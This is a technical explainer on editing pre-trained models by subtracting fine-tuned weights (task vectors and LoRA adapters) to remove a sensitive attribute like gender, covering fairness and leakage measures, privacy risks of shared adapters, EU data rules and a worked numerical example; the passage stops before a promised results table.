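# Removing a sensitive attribute from a pre-trained model by subtracting fine-tuned weights

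## What the method does and where it came from

Subtracting fine-tuned weights is a way of editing a trained neural network, intended to make its predictions depend less on a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not affect them. The editor trains a copy of the network to recognise the attribute, calculates how that training changed the copy's weights (its learned numbers), and subtracts that change from the original network's weights. Researchers consider the technique a form of machine unlearning. It is appealing largely because the edit itself takes little computation, being a single subtraction, and needs none of the original training data.

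Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the method on photographs of faces in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. They started with ViT-Base, an image model with 86.6 million weights, pre-trained on 14 million general photographs. They trained it to tell men from women, subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model, and then trained the edited model to sort faces from UTK-Face, a collection of 20,000 images, into people over 40 and people aged 40 or under. The subtraction was meant to make the age predictions vary less with gender than those of an unedited model, but the study found no clear benefit. The method does allow a compliance officer who holds the gender labels to give a developer the weight change without sharing the labels.

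### Weights, heads and adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and most of its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A pre-trained model is a network already trained on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning means training it further, usually briefly, on a smaller set of examples for one job. The last layer, the classification head, turns the model's features (the numbers that the earlier layers compute for each image) into a prediction. A general image model has no head for gender or age group, so the developer adds a new one for each job and trains it together with the change in the weights.

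Write θ0 for all the pre-trained weights taken together and θ_ft for the same weights after fine-tuning. Their difference is the task vector:

Δθ = θ_ft − θ0

Adding Δθ to θ0 gives back the fine-tuned model. Negation goes the other way:

θ_new = θ0 − λΔθ

The scale λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the size of the edit. If training on gender moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in Δθ is 0.03, and negation with λ = 0.5 changes the original weight from 0.50 to 0.485. The same calculation applies to every weight the two models share. The gender head is excluded because the original model didn't have one.

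Why should this do anything? Let L(θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error at recognising gender. For small changes,

L(θ0 + Δθ) ≈ L(θ0) + ∇L(θ0) · Δθ

where the gradient ∇L records how the loss responds to each weight. Fine-tuning lowered the loss, so the last term is negative. Flip the sign of Δθ and that term turns positive, so the loss should rise. The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the approximation holds only close to θ0, and a large enough step in almost any direction will damage a model at almost any job. The more serious trouble is that L measures the error of the features together with one particular head. A rise in L may mean that the features no longer carry gender. It may equally mean that they carry it in a form that no longer fits the old head, in which case a new head could pick it up again.

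Many practitioners do not fine-tune all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the pre-trained weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns,

W = W0 + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. The pair of thin matrices is the LoRA adapter. In ViT-Base the matrices that usually receive one are 768 by 768, or about 590,000 numbers each; with r = 4, the value in the face study, B and A together hold 6,144. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. The product BA then plays the part of Δθ for that matrix, and the final model in the face study has

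W = W0 − λB₁A₁ + B₂A₂

with B₁A₁ from the training on gender and B₂A₂ from the later training on age group. Only B₂, A₂ and the age head change during that last stage.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the first round of training was about, so it is easy to confuse two rather different edits. An attribute component is the task vector or LoRA adapter from training a model to predict the sensitive attribute, here gender, and subtracting it targets what the model can recognise. A bias component comes from training a model on stereotyped or otherwise biased material, such as text in which every nurse is a woman, and subtracting it targets what the model tends to produce. Most of the favourable results in the literature concern bias components, and they are not evidence about attribute components without further argument.

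### What "unlearning" can mean

The term "machine unlearning" is confusing because its meaning has widened. The field developed from about 2016 in response to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers read that right as extending to models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the term first meant removing the effect of particular training records from a model, then with generative AI came to include suppressing certain kinds of output.

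In principle, a method for deleting records succeeds if the resulting model matches one trained from scratch without them. Retraining is often far too expensive, but it sets a clear standard for cheaper methods. To test whether a behaviour has been suppressed, researchers instead prompt the edited model, count how often the unwanted output still appears, and check that the model remains useful for other things.

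Removing information about an attribute fits neither description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, illustrate this with systems that learn only from which users chose which items. These systems never receive anyone's gender, but ordinary classifiers can still infer it from the vectors the systems compute for users, because taste and gender are somewhat correlated. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, since there is no gender entry to delete and the same pattern would form again. Similarly, an image model can learn to separate men from women using photographs without gender labels. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which can be extracted from a trained model although no record states it. Deletion methods work on observed information, but gender in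 a face model's features is mostly latent.

Success at one of these aims is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. For example, deleting a record completely may not suppress the sensitive information it contained. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. When a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model still produces a correct statement about the person's health.

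Suppression can also leave information in place. An output filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to identify Spiderman, so the system still contains information about him even though users no longer see him. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined language models that rely on shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share when judging whether one follows from the other. Retraining a model to answer without a shortcut made that shortcut *easier* to extract from its internal features. The biases studied were quirks of datasets and had nothing to do with gender, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that a model can give less biased answers without its features containing less information about the bias.

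Removing information about a protected attribute does not guarantee fair predictions either. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared debiasing methods on classifying the sentiment of tweets and predicting people's professions. They found no correlation between how well a method hid the protected attribute in the features and how evenly the resulting model performed across groups. One method used demographic information to even out its predictions, and could do well on fairness of outcome even though it did nothing to hide the attribute.

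### Measuring fairness and leakage

Since an edit can succeed by one measure and fail by another, the measures need exact definitions. Suppose an age classifier sees 200 photographs, half of women and half of men, and "over 40" counts as the positive prediction. Here are some invented counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 100 |
| Really over 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Really over 40, and predicted over 40 | 24 | 45 |
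| Really 40 or under, but predicted over 40 | 6 | 5 |
| All predictions of "over 40" | 30 | 50 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the model gives the positive prediction, regardless of the true label. Here it is 50/100 − 30/100, or 0.20. The true-positive-rate gap is the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model correctly identifies. The model identifies 24 of the 30 women over 40 (0.80) and 45 of the 50 men (0.90), so the gap is 0.10. Zero is ideal for both measures, and Kamalaruban and colleagues treat differences above 0.1 as a frequent sign of bias.

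A perfect classifier would find every real positive in both groups, so its true-positive-rate gap would be zero. Its demographic parity difference would still be 0.20, because 50 of the men and only 30 of the women in this set really are over 40. Whether that difference is unfair depends on the use. Equal approval rates might well be desirable in loan decisions, but when guessing ages it would be odd to require errors just to make the totals equal.

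Leakage is how well someone can still predict the sensitive attribute from a model's features after the removal. To measure it, researchers freeze the edited model, train a new classifier (a probe) on its features, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of guessing.

The answer depends on the test images as well as the model, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out in defining when a model "encodes" group membership. Suppose, with the counts above, that the features carried only a person's true age group. Guessing "man" for everyone over 40 and "woman" for everyone else would be right for 50 men and 70 women, or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. No edit could remove that much leakage without also harming the age predictions. Some tests therefore use conditional leakage, which is leakage among cases that share the same label on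 the real task, such as the over-40s alone. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) warns that the true-positive-rate gap, a fairness measure, is also a poor indicator when label and attribute are correlated, since removing the attribute then lowers task performance as well. This is one reason to report utility, meaning how well the model does its intended task, next to any fairness figure.

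### The first experiments with negation

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector and showed that adding these vectors can combine skills and subtracting them can remove skills. Subtraction, or negation, began as a way to make models worse at chosen tasks. The researchers had in mind uses close to attribute removal, such as reducing biases from pre-training and stopping an image classifier from recognising faces.

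Their main forgetting experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The text side of CLIP supplies the classification head, so they could keep that head frozen and didn't have to train a new one. They left models that need a new head to future work, and a gender classifier built on ViT-Base is one of those models.

There were eight target tasks, including makes of car, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. For each of them Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, subtracted the task vector from the original model, and measured accuracy both on the target and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that served as the control. They compared negation with a random change of the same size in each layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains a model directly to do badly. For the largest version of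 CLIP, ViT-L/14, the average accuracies in per cent were these:

| Model | Eight target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| After negation | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| After a random change | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| After gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Negation lowered accuracy by 45.8 points on the targets and 2.6 on ImageNet. The random change lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but barely affected the targets, so the drop depends on the direction of the task vector and is not just the effect of disturbing the weights. Gradient ascent destroyed accuracy on the targets and on nearly everything else. The small loss on ImageNet is partly a result of the design, because for each task the researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The experiment therefore measured how far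 target accuracy falls within that limit.

The drop in accuracy also varied widely around the average. On SUN397, a set of scenes such as churches and towers, accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. The ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, so a model whose answers were unrelated to the digit in the picture would score about 10%. A score of 2.7% is possible only if the answers still depend on the digit and are systematically wrong. Judged by task performance, this was the most complete forgetting of the eight tasks, yet the model plainly still contained information about the digit. Ilharco and colleagues trained no probes on the edited features, so their results don't measure leakage on any of the tasks.

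The experiment closest to removing a personal attribute was one of the less successful. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP to identify around a thousand celebrities from close to a million pictures, then subtracted the resulting change in weights. Accuracy at naming people fell, but less than it did for other skills such as reading text in images. They suggest this is because fine-tuning had improved accuracy only slightly. Across the eight main tasks, the more accuracy fine-tuning added, the more subtraction removed, and they list as a limitation that subtraction works poorly on skills a model already has. CLIP could easily already be good at telling men from women in photographs, which would make that ability hard to remove this way.

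The same work also tests the method on language, with a vector closer to a bias component. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI text generator, on online comments with high toxicity scores until 57% of its outputs were toxic according to an automatic classifier. Subtracting that change from the original model cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% in a sample of a thousand. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. The effect was weaker in smaller models, and in GPT-2 Small toxic outputs fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%. As with ImageNet, the researchers chose λ to keep perplexity within half a point of the original.

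One explanation for why the control tasks survive is that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, as Ilharco and colleagues observed. The overlap is larger between similar tasks, such as recognising digits from two different datasets. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) later proved that if the vectors are close to orthogonal and fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little, subtracting one vector leaves the loss on the other tasks almost unchanged. This guarantee applies to unrelated tasks, but recognising gender and judging age both draw on the same faces, and how far their vectors overlap in any given model is an open question.

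A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the method from whole models to adapters in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. Flipping the sign of every weight in a LoRA adapter does not negate it, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Only one matrix should change sign, and they chose B. They also negated (IA)³ modules, which are even smaller and multiply a model's internal signals by a trainable vector l. The entries of l start at 1, which leaves the signals unchanged, so the opposite of l is 2 − l. For example, an entry that had grown to 1.3 becomes 0.7.

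They then repeated the toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, with these results:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning, negated | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| (IA)³, negated | 0.9% | 16.92 |
| LoRA, negated | 0.1% | 16.67 |

The LoRA adapter removed the most toxicity, although it had instilled less than full fine-tuning (34.3% toxic outputs against 50.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change far fewer weights. The ranking calls for some caution because each figure comes from a thousand generated sentences, of which roughly one was toxic with LoRA and nine with (IA)³. Negating a full fine-tune of the same model also gave different results in the two studies, with 0.8% toxic outputs in the earlier work and 2.0% in Zhang and colleagues' paper. *NegMerge* (2024), a later refinement of negation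 for image models, reports that results are highly sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, which may partly explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's language model LLaMA with an adapter for following instructions. They trained that adapter further on 26,792 examples of toxic replies, took the difference between the toxic adapter and the original, and subtracted it from the original with λ = 0.4. On a hundred toxic instructions, the share of toxic replies fell from 20% to 6%. On a hundred ordinary instructions, there were no toxic replies before or after, and the average helpfulness score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 7.87 to 7.63.

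These toxicity figures all describe what the models wrote. A model can stop writing insults while its features still separate insults from polite remarks, and neither team tested for that. This may not matter much for a text generator, since people object to the output, but it matters much more in the face study. Kamalaruban and colleagues took the negated adapter from this work on toxicity but trained it on gender labels instead of offensive text. After subtracting it, they trained a new head and a new adapter, which could use any gender information the edit had left behind.

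## Training the component to be subtracted

The face study freezes the weights of a copy of ViT-Base, then attaches a LoRA adapter to some of its matrices and a new classification head to its last layer. It trains the adapter and head together on photographs labelled by gender to tell men from women. The result is an ordinary gender classifier, trained without any fairness or forgetting objective. Only the adapter is used in the next step.

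### The training loss

Write φ for the adapter (all its A and B matrices together) and w for the gender head. Kamalaruban and colleagues choose φ and w to minimise

L(φ, w) = CE(θ0 + φ, w) + λ_norm · R(φ)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, averaged over the photographs. If p is the model's estimated probability that a photograph shows a man, the loss for that photograph is −log p if it shows a man and −log(1 − p) if it shows a woman. For a photograph of a man, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

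R is the norm penalty. In the notation used above for LoRA it is

R(φ) = Σ ( ‖BᵀB − I‖² + ‖AAᵀ − I‖² )

where the sum runs over the adapted matrices, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. With r = 4, BᵀB is a 4 by 4 table. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of B's four columns, and the other entries measure how far the columns overlap. The first term is zero when all four columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the second term does the same for the rows of A. The penalty discourages the adapter from using its four directions for the same thing.

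The penalty pushes B to grow, although its name suggests that it keeps the adapter small. B starts at zero, where its term in the penalty equals 4 for every adapted matrix, and the term falls as B's columns grow towards length one. If training satisfied the penalty completely, BA would have the same overall size however little the model had to learn about gender. With a weak penalty, the cross-entropy would mostly determine the size. The balance depends on λ_norm (separate from the scale λ), but the study's training details don't include its value.

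The other reported settings include five passes over the data in batches of 256, a learning rate of 0.0001, and dropout of 0.1, which randomly switches off a tenth of the adapter's inputs during training. LoRA adapters usually go on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. These matrices help determine which parts of the image the model draws information from and what it passes on. ViT-Base has 24 of them, so an adapter of this kind holds about 147,000 numbers, less than 0.2% of the model.

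### What the adapter learns

The head turns an image's features f into a score w · f, plus a constant, and the score into p. With g = 1 for a man and g = 0 for a woman, the gradient of one photograph's loss with respect to its features is

∂CE/∂f = (p − g) w

Training moves features against this gradient, so it pushes men's features along w and women's features in the opposite direction. The strength of the push is the size of the error, p − g.

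The adapter can produce that movement only by responding to visible features such as hair length, beards, make-up and jaw shape, several of which also help indicate age. ViT-Base learned from general photographs in 21,843 categories, so some of the training on portraits probably teaches it general face features that any face task would need. An attribute component therefore probably mixes these with features more specific to gender, and subtraction removes both. This is inferred from how the training works, since Kamalaruban and colleagues did not examine what their adapter contained. One possible remedy is to train a second adapter on the same photographs for a label unrelated to gender and subtract only the difference between the two, much as Zhang and colleagues did with Alpaca-LoRA.

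The gradient also shows why there may be little to subtract. If the original features already separate men from women, the head alone can learn a w that makes most errors small, and the gradient reaching the adapter shrinks. Suppose that men and women differ on average by 2.0 along w in the original model and by 2.2 after training (invented numbers). The component adds only 0.2. To a first approximation, subtracting it from the original model with λ = 1 leaves a gap of 1.8, and a new head could predict gender almost as easily as before. Closing the gap would take λ = 10, which is far outside the usual range and probably far beyond where the approximation holds. This fits the earlier observation by Ilharco and colleagues that subtraction removes more when fine-tuning has added more. A strong norm penalty could still make such an adapter large, but with the errors already small, the gradient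 would do little to direct the extra weight change towards gender.

One can check, with little compute, how much of the model's ability to recognise gender the component has captured by training a head alone on the frozen features and comparing its accuracy with that of the adapter and head together. If the head alone reaches 96% and the two together reach 97%, the component has captured very little of that ability. Kamalaruban and colleagues report neither accuracy.

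Dropping the head discards w, the direction in the features that corresponds to gender. In the example, the classifier's ability to predict gender comes mostly from the original features and w, neither of which is in the component. Someone who kept w could measure the gap between genders along it before and after the subtraction, but a small gap along w would not rule out a large one along another direction.

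### Attribute labels or biased material

A bias component comes from the same kind of training on different data. For example, a language model can be fine-tuned on stereotyped sentences in which nurses are always "she" and engineers always "he". The loss is now the negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, averaged over the text. A language model already has an output layer that predicts words, so there is no head to add before training or discard afterwards.

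Training on stereotypes and training on gender labels should therefore produce different directions in weight space. Training on stereotypes strengthens the link between an occupation and a pronoun, and negation should weaken that link. The model still needs to represent the meaning of "she", and there is no reason to expect negation to remove it. Training on gender labels strengthens the recognition of gender itself, without linking it to the real task. In the face study, any link between gender and predicted age forms later, when the developer trains the age classifier. Preventing that link is much harder than weakening an existing one, because the subtraction must leave the model so poor at recognizing gender that later training cannot use it.

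A component trained on biased text also learns features of that text that are unrelated to the bias. If every sentence follows the pattern "The nurse said that she was tired", the component will also capture short sentences, reported speech and tiredness. Training a second component on matched sentences without the stereotype, then subtracting only the difference between the two from the model, would help to exclude these features. A vector trained on the real task using only one group's data instead captures whatever helps with that task in that group.

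For an image classifier, the nearest equivalent of stereotyped text is a deliberately skewed training set, for example one in which nearly everyone over 40 is a man. Building one requires photographs labelled with both age and gender. Many organisations can't combine those labels, which is the main practical reason for using an attribute component instead.

### Two parties and one adapter

Kamalaruban and colleagues designed their study for a setting in which a developer and a compliance officer have the same public base model but may not give each other raw data or classification heads. The developer has images with task labels, such as age group, and the compliance officer has other images, from a similar population, labeled for the sensitive attribute. The two exchange only adapters.

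This rules out many standard methods. Some add a fairness penalty to the training loss, which requires the attribute of each person in the training data. Others estimate the missing attribute with a predictor, which requires the officer's prediction head. Subtraction needs only one transfer. The officer trains the gender adapter and sends it to the developer, who does the rest.

The arrangement does not specify who checks the result. Calculating a demographic parity difference requires predictions and gender for the same people, and calculating a true-positive-rate gap also requires their true age group. Neither party has all of this data. Kamalaruban and colleagues could calculate both measures because their face datasets include every label, but in practice the two parties would need a test set with both gender and age labels, or a third party trusted to hold one.

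Withholding the head also gives limited protection, because a developer could fit a replacement using public data. The base model plus the adapter is a feature extractor tuned to separate men from women, and public collections such as CelebA (202,599 faces with 40 labelled attributes) include gender labels. At most, the arrangement may protect information about the people in the officer's files.

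### What a shared adapter may reveal

The most studied risk is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training examples slightly better than similar unseen examples. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tests fifteen such attacks on language models fine-tuned with LoRA. It measures success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, where guessing gives 0.5. Against Llama-2, the best attacks reached 0.72 to 0.78 on three datasets, even with conservative settings chosen to avoid overfitting. The attacks improved when the attacker compared the fine-tuned model with its public base model, because the comparison separates text that the adapter made easier to predict from text that was already easy. In the two-party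 arrangement, the developer has that base model by design.

The developer also has data resembling the officer's, which a newer attack uses. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. Their attacker trains one adapter on similar data that excludes the record in question, records how its weights vary late in training, and uses this to generate 15 plausible variants. If the target model fits the record much better than the variants do, the record was probably in its training data. The attack was tested on business invoices, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of documents outside the training data. It identified 38% of the training documents when the target was a LoRA adapter with 5 million trainable numbers, 27% for a smaller type of adapter with 720,000, and only 6% for one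 with 10,000.

A face adapter with 147,000 numbers falls between the last two in size, but that isn't enough to estimate its risk. The attacker's adapter was ordinary LoRA in all three cases, so part of the decline comes from the mismatch between adapter types. More importantly, the attacks in both attack studies use the model's predictions, but the officer in the face study keeps the head that produces them. A developer would have to attack through a replacement head, which neither attack study tried. Lacking the original head probably makes the attack harder, though no one has measured by how much.

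An adapter may also reveal facts about the dataset as a whole. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, estimated quantities such as the share of female patients in a set of medical conversations. In one of their attacks, the attacker fine-tunes many models on data with known shares, records how often certain words appear in their output, and trains another model to predict the share from those frequencies. A face classifier produces no text, but older attacks of this kind on classifiers take the weights as input. Sampling men and women equally would partly hide the gender ratio in the officer's data, but not the mix of ages or ethnic groups.

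Two studies from 2026 read adapters' weights without running the model, so their methods would still work without the head. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) collected adapters for an image generator, each trained on CelebA faces chosen by attribute, and predicted those attributes from the weights with an AUC of 0.90. Three general-purpose networks given the raw A and B matrices reached only 0.49 to 0.61. The raw matrices are hard to learn from because many pairs have the same product, since (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix G. *W2T* therefore first converted every adapter to a standard form. An officer who sees a simple attack on an adapter fail thus learns little about how safe the adapter is.

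Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 language-model adapters on 18 datasets and used summary statistics of their weights to match each adapter to its dataset. Every match was correct, even after Rane added adapters trained on fresh samples from the same datasets. Identifying the general subject of an unfamiliar dataset was much harder. Accuracy was 42%, against 20% for guessing, and the uncertainty range included 20%. So a developer who could train adapters on several candidate datasets might well work out which one the officer had used.

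Among the defences Ran and colleagues tested, only dropout and leaving some layers out of fine-tuning reduced membership inference while preserving the model's usefulness. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, did not preserve usefulness. Kamalaruban and colleagues propose differential privacy for future work on shared adapters but expect a similar difficulty.

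### The EU rule on sensitive data

European law restricts who may train such a component when the attribute belongs to a "special category" of personal data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced by CED (2026), a European dentists' body, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, though labels for them are still personal data under the general rules. Using race labels to remove race from a face model would require a specific exception.

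The AI Act originally contained one in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk AI systems only. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may now exceptionally process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet all of these conditions:

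- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects it, including pseudonymisation.
- The provider controls and documents access, and only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality have it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
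- The provider's processing records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk AI systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It applies to them only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph does not require anyone to look for bias.

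The ban on access by other parties fits an arrangement in which the officer never shares the labels. Article 4a does not settle whether an adapter trained on those labels counts as the data itself, but the case that it does grows stronger the more an attacker can recover from adapters. The article also does not mention outside auditors, who may be neither providers nor deployers. Strict necessity could be the hardest condition to meet, because it is difficult to show that processing is necessary for a correction that has shown no clear benefit.

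### A checklist for training

- Match the data. The officer's images should resemble the developer's in framing, quality and the people shown. In the face study both labels came from the same collections, so its results describe a closer match than most organisations could expect.
- Balance the classes, as Kamalaruban and colleagues did, and look for other imbalances. If the men in the set are older than the women, the adapter can use age as a clue to gender, and subtraction will then remove part of what an age classifier needs.
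- Keep the rank low unless the gender classifier clearly needs more. A higher rank leaves more room for general face features and for memorising individuals. Rane found that the size of an adapter's weight change varies with rank, so a scale chosen at one rank may not suit another.
- Decide which matrices to adapt, and record the choice. Subtraction cannot alter a matrix that had no adapter, so gender information that the model computes elsewhere may survive.
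- Train with several random seeds (the face study used three) and compare the products BA, since A and B can differ between runs even when their product is the same. If the products have little in common, much of each component is an accident of its training run.

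## Subtracting the component and choosing the scale

Once the gender adapter exists, subtracting it is quick. For every matrix that has an adapter, the editor computes

W_new = W0 − λBA

and leaves the rest of the model alone. The sign and the scale can both go wrong at this step, and the sign is much the easier of the two to get right.

### Reversing a LoRA adapter

The model uses B and A only through their product, so the product must change sign. For example, a rank-1 adapter for a 2 by 2 matrix could have a column B with entries 2 and 1, and a row A with entries 0.3 and −0.1.

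| Matrices used | First row of the product | Second row of the product |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.3, −0.1 |
| −B and A | −0.6, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| B and −A | −0.6, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| −B and −A | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.3, −0.1 |

Reversing the update requires flipping the sign of only one of the adapter's two matrices, because flipping both leaves the update unchanged. Negating every number reverses an ordinary task vector, but in an adapter file it flips both matrices, so the edit adds the gender component to the model instead of subtracting it. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe flipping either matrix, but not both.

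The scale λ should also multiply only one of the two matrices. Multiplying both by λ multiplies their product by λ², so an intended scale of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Most LoRA software also multiplies BA by a constant fixed before training, and leaving it out changes the effective λ by that factor. Comparing the matrix's output for the same input x before and after the edit catches all of these mistakes. The difference, W_new x − W0 x, should equal −λ times what the adapter contributed in the trained gender classifier.

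An editor can also subtract only part of an adapter. *MAAT* (2026), a method for making language models forget chosen material, scores each of the adapter's rank dimensions by how closely it relates to that material, and subtracts only the highest-scoring half from B. For the rank-4 adapter in the face study, that would mean subtracting two of the four dimensions.

### A constructed example with two features

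The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model computes two features from each photograph, and each feature is a weighted sum of an attribute g (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and a task signal t (+1 for someone over 40, −1 for anyone else):

f₁ = 0.5g + 1.0t
f₂ = 0.4g − 0.5t

Training on gender adds 1.0g + 0.2t to f₁ and 0.2g to f₂. The 0.2t is there because some cues to gender are also cues to age. Subtracting this component at scale λ gives

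f₁ = (0.5 − λ)g + (1.0 − 0.2λ)t
f₂ = (0.4 − 0.2λ)g − 0.5t

Before the edit, a linear head can recover g exactly as 0.77f₁ + 1.54f₂. The table shows what that head returns after the edit, and which new head would then recover g exactly.

| λ | f₁ | f₂ | Old head returns | New head that recovers g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5g + 1.0t | 0.4g − 0.5t | g | 0.77f₁ + 1.54f₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.9t | 0.3g − 0.5t | 0.46g − 0.08t | 1.85f₁ + 3.33f₂ |
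| 1 | −0.5g + 0.8t | 0.2g − 0.5t | −0.08g − 0.15t | −5.56f₁ − 8.89f₂ |
| 2 | −1.5g + 0.6t | −0.5t | −1.15g − 0.31t | −0.67f₁ − 0.80f₂ |

At λ = 0.5, f₁ no longer contains the attribute, but f₂ still does. At λ = 1, f₁ contains it again with the opposite sign. The attribute disappears from f₂ only at λ = 2, when f₁ contains three times as much of it as at the start. No scale removes the attribute from both features, because subtracting the component does not change them in proportion to how much of g each originally contained. Meanwhile, the weight of the task signal in f₁ falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

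The old head's accuracy is a very misleading measure of how much gender information the edit removes. At λ = 1 the sign of its output depends only on t, so if men and women have the same age mix, it classifies gender correctly half the time, no better than guessing. At λ = 2 it misclassifies everyone, much like the CLIP model that scored 2.7% on handwritten digits after negation. Yet a new head recovers g perfectly in every row. Someone who judged the edit by the old head would wrongly conclude that λ = 1 had removed gender completely.

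Noise in real features helps hide gender a little, because the new head at λ = 1 needs large weights, which amplify the noise. If both features carry independent noise of the same size, the error in the recovered g is 1.7 times that size at λ = 0, 3.8 times at λ = 0.5, 10.5 times at λ = 1 and 1.0 times at λ = 2. Subtraction would therefore partly hide gender around λ = 1, but at λ = 2 it would make gender easier to read than in the unedited model.

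At one scale between 0 and 2, about 0.87, no linear head can recover g exactly, because the two features become multiples of each other and contain only the mixture t − 0.45g. This is hardly a success, since nothing can separate t from g, and any age score computed from these features shifts with gender.

This is typical of low-rank subtraction. Suppose W0 is an invertible square matrix, so its output determines its input. The determinant of W0 − λBA is a polynomial in λ of degree at most r, so at most r values of λ make the edited matrix non-invertible (at most four per matrix at rank 4). At every other scale, the edited matrix preserves all the information in its input, although some of it may be too faint to use. Subtraction therefore has no built-in tendency to delete information. This does not prove that gender survives in the final features, because the layers of a real network also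 contain nonlinear steps, which can lose information.

### Why subtraction reverses the effect of training

The earlier first-order argument about the loss applies equally to any number h(x; θ) that the model computes from a photograph x, such as a feature or a score:

h(x; θ0 − λΔθ) ≈ h(x; θ0) − λΔθ · ∇h(x; θ0)

If training on gender raised some feature of a photograph by 0.3, subtraction at λ = 0.5 should lower it by about 0.15. The formula applies to every output of the model, including those unrelated to gender. An age score stays about the same only if Δθ · ∇h is close to zero for that score.

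Subtraction is also closely related to gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that after one epoch (one pass over the data) of gradient descent, the task vector equals the negative gradient of the loss times the learning rate. *Model Merging* (2026) states that this is exact when the whole dataset goes into a single update. Subtracting such a vector is one step of gradient ascent. Over several epochs the relation holds only approximately, and *On Task Vectors and Gradients* bounds the error for simple feed-forward networks. The face study trained for five epochs in batches of 256, so the relation is a rough guide at best for that study.

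Gradient ascent and negation are similar methods, but in the first forgetting experiments gradient ascent ruined CLIP and negation did not. The likely reason is that gradient ascent computes a new direction after every step and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the damage can continue indefinitely. Negation moves the weights along one fixed line, and λ sets how far they move.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested how far the first-order formula describes real models. They replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around θ0, for which the formula is exact, and repeated the forgetting experiments with the same eight target tasks and the same requirement to keep 95% of ImageNet accuracy. The average accuracies in per cent were these:

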